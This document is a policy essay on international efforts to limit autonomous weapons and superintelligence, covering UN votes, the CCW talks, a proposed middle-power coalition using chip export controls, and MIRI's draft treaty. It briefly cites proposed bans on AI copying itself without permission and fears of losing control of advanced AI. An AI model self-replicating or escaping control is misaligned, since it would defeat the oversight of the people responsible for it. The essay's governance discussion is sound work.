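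Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Ukraine all abstained in 2024. The first four have since left the landmine ban, and Ukraine claims to have suspended it. States that fear a Russian attack were apparently as wary of giving up autonomous weapons as they later were of giving up mines. But total abstentions fell from 15 in 2024 to 7 in 2025, so some governments changed their minds.

Support drops when a resolution concerns nuclear forces. Another 2025 resolution, on AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons, demanded human control over those systems. That seems a modest request, but the resolution passed in committee by only 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports.

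### Two more years of talks

The CCW's members hold a major review every five years. Before the November 2026 review, a group of government experts agreed on elements that rules on autonomous weapons might contain, but not on whether the rules should be binding. In September, Human Rights Watch judged the experts' text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026).

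Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting those negotiations, and around 100 countries wanted binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The United States had suggested spending five years on voluntary guidelines instead. According to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the organisers to cancel some formal meetings, and diplomats argued over a few words until after 4 a.m. on the last day.

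At UN talks on autonomous weapons, some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the members agreed to "develop" an instrument, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts now have two years to write it and to recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The Red Cross called the agreement a missed opportunity.

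Nakamitsu has a point, since Russia or the United States could have blocked even this mandate. But both will still have that veto in 2028, and armies will have had two more years to buy and use the weapons. Observers already disagree about how much armies use them. WGCU reports that people still control the AI-assisted weapons used in Ukraine and Gaza. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that, according to activists, drones able to strike on their own have appeared in a few conflicts.

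### Should supporters leave, as the landmine campaign did?

For years, campaigners have considered moving the talks elsewhere. Stop Killer Robots (2020), the coalition that leads the campaign, cited the landmine and cluster munition bans as precedents for leaving a forum where one state can overrule the rest. After the 2026 conference, some observers and former military officials again said states should be ready to leave.

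A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably have enough supporters. 163 states have voted for rules on these weapons, compared with the 122 that adopted the nuclear ban treaty. France, Germany and Italy are among the countries that want a strict timetable for binding rules, so a treaty might attract some countries with substantial armies, as the landmine ban did. But a government risks little by voting for a UN resolution, and some of the 163 would surely stay out of a treaty that the United States had rejected.

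Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, two German political scientists, argue that the landmine strategy suits this technology badly. They compared the campaign with those against landmines and against lasers that blind people, and found that autonomous weapons lack several features that helped the earlier bans:

- A landmine is a recognisable object. Autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon and operators can switch on or off, so it's hard to say which weapons a ban would cover.
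- Mines tear off limbs and lasers destroy eyes. An autonomous drone leaves the same wounds as a remote-controlled one, so campaigners have no distinctive injury to show the public.
- Campaigners could argue that mines can't tell a soldier from a child. Better software may one day let autonomous weapons distinguish people at least as well as human operators do.
- The phrase "killer robots" attracts attention, but it also makes the subject sound like science fiction and has helped opponents call the talks premature.

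Rosert and Sauer want campaigners to argue that letting a machine decide to kill someone violates human dignity, which would remain true however accurate the machine became. They would also replace the ban with a duty to keep human control over attacks, which would avoid having to list forbidden weapons. But negotiators would still have to decide how much control is enough. An operator who approves a computer's targets every few seconds has very little control in practice, despite having some on paper.

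The two authors also advise staying in the CCW and pressing for decisions by majority vote. After 2026, this is their least convincing suggestion, because the states that benefit from the veto would have to give it up. Russia spent much of the November conference using the rules of procedure to slow it down.

Blinding lasers are the one weapon that CCW members have banned completely, and they did so in 1995, before any army had deployed such lasers widely. The Red Cross had held four meetings of experts to prepare for the ban. The United States at first opposed it, then adopted its own policy of not using the weapons and became a leading supporter. It also got the narrow wording it wanted, which covers only lasers designed to cause permanent blindness and leaves armies free to use others for aiming and measuring distance. So a consensus forum can produce a ban, but in this case the leading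 military power gave up something it could easily do without. Autonomous drones are much harder for armies to give up because they keep working when an enemy jams their radio link.

A treaty on autonomous weapons would also be difficult to enforce by damaging violators' reputations. Anews notes that public information doesn't always show how involved a human was in a particular attack. Investigators can identify a cluster munition from its fragments, but a wrecked drone may not reveal whether a person or a machine chose the target. An army accused of breaking the rule could claim that an operator had approved the strike, and outsiders would have little evidence to contradict it.

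### Appeals to stop before the technology exists

Two public appeals in 2025 tried to establish norms for AI. In September more than 200 prominent people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, including the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the former Irish president Mary Robinson. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do and what nobody may use it for. The suggested bans included AI controlling nuclear weapons and copying itself without permission.

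The second appeal came in October, when the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported building it. Scher and colleagues mention the statement in explaining their own draft treaty. Hinton and Bengio also signed this one, alongside political opponents such as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Susan Rice, who advised Barack Obama and Joe Biden.

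Official responses have been weak. Two days after the red-lines appeal, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to govern AI centrally. The General Assembly had already created a scientific panel and an annual dialogue on AI, but they cannot impose limits. Neither the United States nor China has accepted the prohibition.

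These appeals face a problem that the campaign against nuclear weapons doesn't. A norm can discourage a leader from using a bomb that already exists. People who fear superintelligence believe the danger begins when somebody builds it, so a norm against using it would come too late. The norm would instead have to stop companies from developing a product that may be extremely profitable, before anyone had been hurt. The ban on blinding lasers also came early, but everyone could imagine losing their sight, whereas experts still disagree about what a superintelligence would do.

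### A coalition of middle powers

Amadori and colleagues, in *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, doubt that appeals will be enough to restrain the countries that have frontier AI. In their scenario, AI takes over most of the work of improving AI, so whoever has the best system would also improve it fastest, and the leader's advantage would keep growing. Countries with no chance of winning could only attach themselves to one of the leaders and hope that it respected their independence afterwards, which the researchers call the "Vassal's Wager".

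They have since proposed that middle powers form a coalition to stop everyone, including the United States and China, from building superintelligence. Members would accept inspections and limits on AI like those in MIRI's draft treaty. The agreement would then put pressure on outsiders in stages:

1. Members stop exporting AI chips and related hardware and software to non-members, and restrict imports of their AI services.
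2. If an outsider continues with dangerous research, members tighten these controls and add sanctions on particular people and companies.
3. If it goes further, they impose a broad embargo, and eventually cut off all economic relations.
4. In an extreme case, members may treat the research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

The agreement would list in advance which research triggers which penalty, to make the threat predictable. All members would act together, to spread any retaliation across the coalition.

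Nothing would take effect until the signatories represented at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. With this minimum participation rule, no country has to confront a superpower with only a few small partners. The following shares are approximate, based on International Monetary Fund estimates of 2025 output at market exchange rates and UN population estimates for the same year.

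| Possible coalition | World output | World population | Would it qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU and India | 22% | 23% | Yes |
| EU, UK, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia | 30% | 9% | No |
| The same six, with Brazil, Mexico, Indonesia, Nigeria and Bangladesh | 36% | 22% | Yes |
| India, Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria | 7% | 27% | No |
| India, Japan, UK, Canada, South Korea, Australia, Brazil, Mexico and Indonesia, without the EU | 20% | 29% | Yes, barely |
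| The seven states that proposed talks on autonomous weapons | 6% | 5% | No |

The coalition could reach the threshold on paper. The United States and China produce about 43% of world output, so it would need countries that produce roughly a third of the remainder. It would have to include both rich countries, for their output, and populous developing countries, for their people. India matters most because it could supply nearly all the required population by itself. But India has its own AI ambitions, abstained in a 2024 vote on autonomous weapons, and has refused to join the NPT for more than fifty years. The EU is also less dependable than the table suggests, because all 27 of its governments must agree before it can impose sanctions.

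Even if the coalition met the threshold, it might not be able to change American policy. In 2024, American exports of goods and services to the EU and India together equaled about 2.6% of US GDP. Losing them, and the imports that American factories need, would be painful, but a government that expected superintelligence to give it a lasting lead over China might accept that.

### Who supplies the chips?

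A boycott would hurt more if its members controlled something the leading countries couldn't replace. For frontier AI, that means the machines, memory and factories that advanced chips depend on, and several middle powers control parts of this supply.

| Country | What it supplies | Ties to the two leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuits | NATO member; ASML makes light sources for its machines in California |
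| Germany | Mirrors and lasers for ASML's machines | NATO member; sells heavily to both the United States and China |
| Taiwan | Almost all advanced AI processors, made by TSMC | Relies on American arms against China, which claims the island |
| South Korea | Most of the fast memory that AI chips need, from SK Hynix and Samsung | Hosts American troops; both companies have factories in China |
| Japan | Silicon wafers and the light-sensitive coatings used to print circuits | Hosts American troops; trades more with China than with any other country |

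If these five acted together, neither leader could get enough of the best new chips for some years. According to MIRI, China has tried to reproduce each step of the process, but progress has been slow because modern chips are so complex. The United States is less exposed because its companies design most AI chips, Micron makes memory, and TSMC has begun producing advanced processors in Arizona. But those factories would still need Dutch machines, parts and maintenance.

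But all five suppliers depend on the United States for their defence. That dependence has helped keep the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Japan out of the nuclear ban treaty. If they won't sign a largely symbolic treaty against American wishes, they are unlikely to cut off supplies to America's most valuable industry. Taiwan would take an even greater risk by doing so, since it might lose American support while China is threatening to take it by force.

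Supplier countries have already been willing to use this leverage against China. At American urging, the Netherlands has kept ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines out of China since 2019, and it and Japan later restricted other equipment. These controls slow China and help the United States, while the coalition is supposed to restrain both. To do that, the suppliers would have to treat the United States, their ally, the same way they treat China.

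China has its own leverage through raw materials. It produces nearly all the world's gallium and refines most of the world's rare earths, which the electronics industry needs. It has already limited exports of both during disputes with the United States, and in a confrontation with the coalition it could limit supplies to factories in Japan, South Korea and Germany.

An embargo would also work slowly, because the leaders would keep the millions of chips already in their data centres. MIRI points out that chips wear out and become obsolete, so a country cut off from new ones would gradually fall behind. That helps a coalition that has several years but does little against a government that expects to finish sooner.

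### When the prize looks close

The proposal warns that pressure will become less effective as AI research becomes more automated, because a leader who thinks superintelligence is near will accept enormous temporary losses for the chance of a permanent victory. Even complete economic isolation might then fail. The proposal therefore recommends starting early, while diplomacy and modest trade penalties could still be enough.

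But early on, middle powers have the least reason to take the risk. Many of their leaders aren't convinced that superintelligence is possible soon, and a confrontation with Washington would damage their economies immediately. The evidence that would persuade them, such as AI systems that plainly improve themselves, would also persuade the countries leading in AI that superintelligence was within reach. The coalition would have to form after the middle powers were persuaded but before the leading countries were, and nobody knows whether there will be such an interval.

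The leading AI states could also break up the coalition by dealing with its members separately. The United States might offer one country a tariff exemption, threaten to withdraw troops from another and promise a third early access to its best models. Critics have raised this objection, and the proposal's designers accept that their first version didn't deal with it. They suggest very heavy penalties for members that defect, and they think bribes and threats would fail against a government convinced that superintelligence would end its independence, whoever built it. That may be true, but a coalition with a fifth of the world's people would include many governments that had joined for trade or prestige, or because their neighbours had.

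*How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, by Leicht, criticises a plan of this kind as an "all-in strategy with no off-ramps" that would reward any member for defecting. Leicht concludes that such different countries would never accept it. He also doubts a milder approach, in which countries use access to their consumers to impose rules on foreign AI companies. He argues that this works best the first time, when the rules are technical and few people have noticed them, and that afterwards the companies and their government are ready to resist.

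Other advice to middle powers assumes that they can't stop the race. Chatham House describes one option, much like the Vassal's Wager, of committing fully to a superpower's AI systems in return for guaranteed access and security. Forethought, a research group, wants middle powers to bargain with what they already have, secure access to frontier AI, build up factories, robots and chip plants, and try to ensure that any superintelligence refuses to crush them. It also advises those with nuclear weapons to keep the ability to retaliate after an attack. If countries such as Britain and France took this advice, powerful AI would give them a new reason to reject the nuclear ban.

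### A right to attack data centres?

The claimed right of self-defence is the most dangerous part of the proposal. The proposal's designers justify this right by the scale of the threat, which they think could include human extinction. They also argue that mutual deterrence keeps a kind of balance between nuclear powers, whereas the winner of a race to superintelligence might have no rival able to deter it.

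International law gives countries without frontier AI little support for using force against those that have it. The UN Charter preserves a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments think this also covers an attack that is about to happen, but training an AI model isn't an attack in the ordinary sense. When Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981 to keep Iraq from building a nuclear bomb, the Security Council condemned the strike unanimously, with the United States voting in favour. Members of a coalition could agree among themselves to treat certain research as an armed attack. But a treaty can't take away the rights of states that never joined it, so the United States and China would keep their full protection under the Charter.

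Great powers, as well as middle powers, might use force against AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predict that great powers will sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence, first through cyberattacks and perhaps by bombing data centres or power supplies. Their argument, as Delaney describes it in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, starts from the fear that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival. Powers such as the United States and China could threaten each other on fairly equal terms, but Indonesia or Brazil could not threaten either of them in the same way, and the nuclear-armed middle powers would risk destruction if they tried.

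An announced red line might speed up the race. A government that expected to be attacked for crossing it would have reason to hide its research, guard its data centres and finish as fast as possible. The threat would deter only a leader who believed that the coalition would detect the breach and be willing to go to war over it. Both are hard to believe when the coalition's members haven't agreed on binding rules for drones.

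### MIRI's coalition, with the leaders inside

MIRI considers the reverse question and argues that a partial coalition could contain the trouble outsiders might cause, as long as it controlled the chips. Some critics of its draft treaty say that a halt is pointless unless every country takes part, because those left out would continue and overtake the rest. MIRI accepts that outsiders could cause serious trouble by poaching researchers, hosting secret projects for members or developing algorithms that need fewer chips. Their companies could also undercut firms that have to pay for inspections.

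The draft requires members to keep their chips at monitored sites, which would also stop outsiders from renting those chips remotely. Members would not sell advanced chips or chip-making equipment to non-members, and would ban imports of non-members' AI services. Countries that joined could use the coalition's monitored computers for approved work, and poorer ones would get help with the costs. The rules against forbidden research would also apply to people abroad, so a scientist who moved to a non-member country to continue it would risk arrest. MIRI would offer such scientists paid work on safer subjects, partly to make them more expensive for outsiders to hire.

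A member could leave, but only after spending 12 months helping to neutralise its monitored chips and other assets useful for superintelligence. If it then tried to build a superintelligence, it would face the draft's escalating penalties, just like a state that had never joined.

All this assumes that the United States and China join early. MIRI says they "would necessarily be key players", along with suppliers such as Taiwan and the Netherlands. It also thinks a halt by the leading country alone would probably fail, because the country in second place would catch up and carry on. It therefore argues that a treaty can work without most countries, but only if the main possessors join.

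| Who joins | What happens to those outside |
|---|---|
| The United States, China and the chip suppliers | They could get few advanced chips, so any large project would be slow and fairly visible |
| The United States and the suppliers, but not China | China would lose imports but keep its existing chips, its own factories and its nuclear deterrent |
| China and the suppliers, but not the United States | The United States would keep the largest stock of chips and the companies that design them, and could threaten to withdraw its protection from the suppliers |
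| The suppliers alone | Both leaders would run short of new chips over several years, if the suppliers could withstand pressure from both |

The second case comes closest to working with only one leader. It would still depend on slowing China enough that better algorithms and Chinese-made chips didn't close the gap. Congress would also have to accept that American companies had stopped training while China continued. Having one leader in the treaty is therefore enough to weaken the other, but probably not to keep the treaty going.

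Even if both leading states joined, MIRI's historical comparisons are discouraging. It cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can deal with states that pursue a dangerous technology, but North Korea built the bomb despite sanctions. MIRI also wants at least as many states to join as have joined the NPT, but four nuclear-armed states, counting North Korea, remain outside that treaty. The world has lived with those four arsenals, but MIRI thinks a single such failure with superintelligence could kill everyone, so its coalition would have to do much better than the NPT did.

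A coalition trying to restrain frontier AI would have one advantage over the nuclear powers of the 1960s. North Korea could mine its own uranium and build its own reactor, whereas no country can yet make the best AI chips alone. How long this advantage lasts depends mainly on China, which is another reason the coalition would want China as a member.

### The leaders talk to each other

In June 2026 the historian Niall Ferguson saw little sign of an agreement between the United States and China to limit AI. His *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026) describes two races, one among a handful of companies and one between the two superpowers, with only money and physical limits to slow them.

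Further efforts that autumn produced no limits on training. In September Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for the industry to coordinate on the speed of development and for countries to cooperate. Later that month the White House and six large technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The American and Chinese governments also announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other.

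None of these gives other countries a vote. But they suggest that some people in the leading companies and governments see a danger in moving too fast, which affects what outsiders could usefully do. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) presents the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it were confident the other would too, because racing raises the risk of war between great powers and of losing control of the technology. It disputes the common view that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

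If the main problem for the United States and China is that neither can see what the other is doing, middle powers could help without coercing anyone. The Netherlands knows where ASML has sent its most advanced chipmaking machines. Taiwan and South Korea could record every advanced processor and memory chip that leaves their factories and share the records with Washington and Beijing. Their allies would find this much easier to accept than an embargo. Sharing this information would help only if both the United States and China already wanted to stop developing frontier AI, and American officials have so far shown more interest in staying ahead of China. But a chip register takes years to build, and these countries could start on one before the two powers had agreed to anything.
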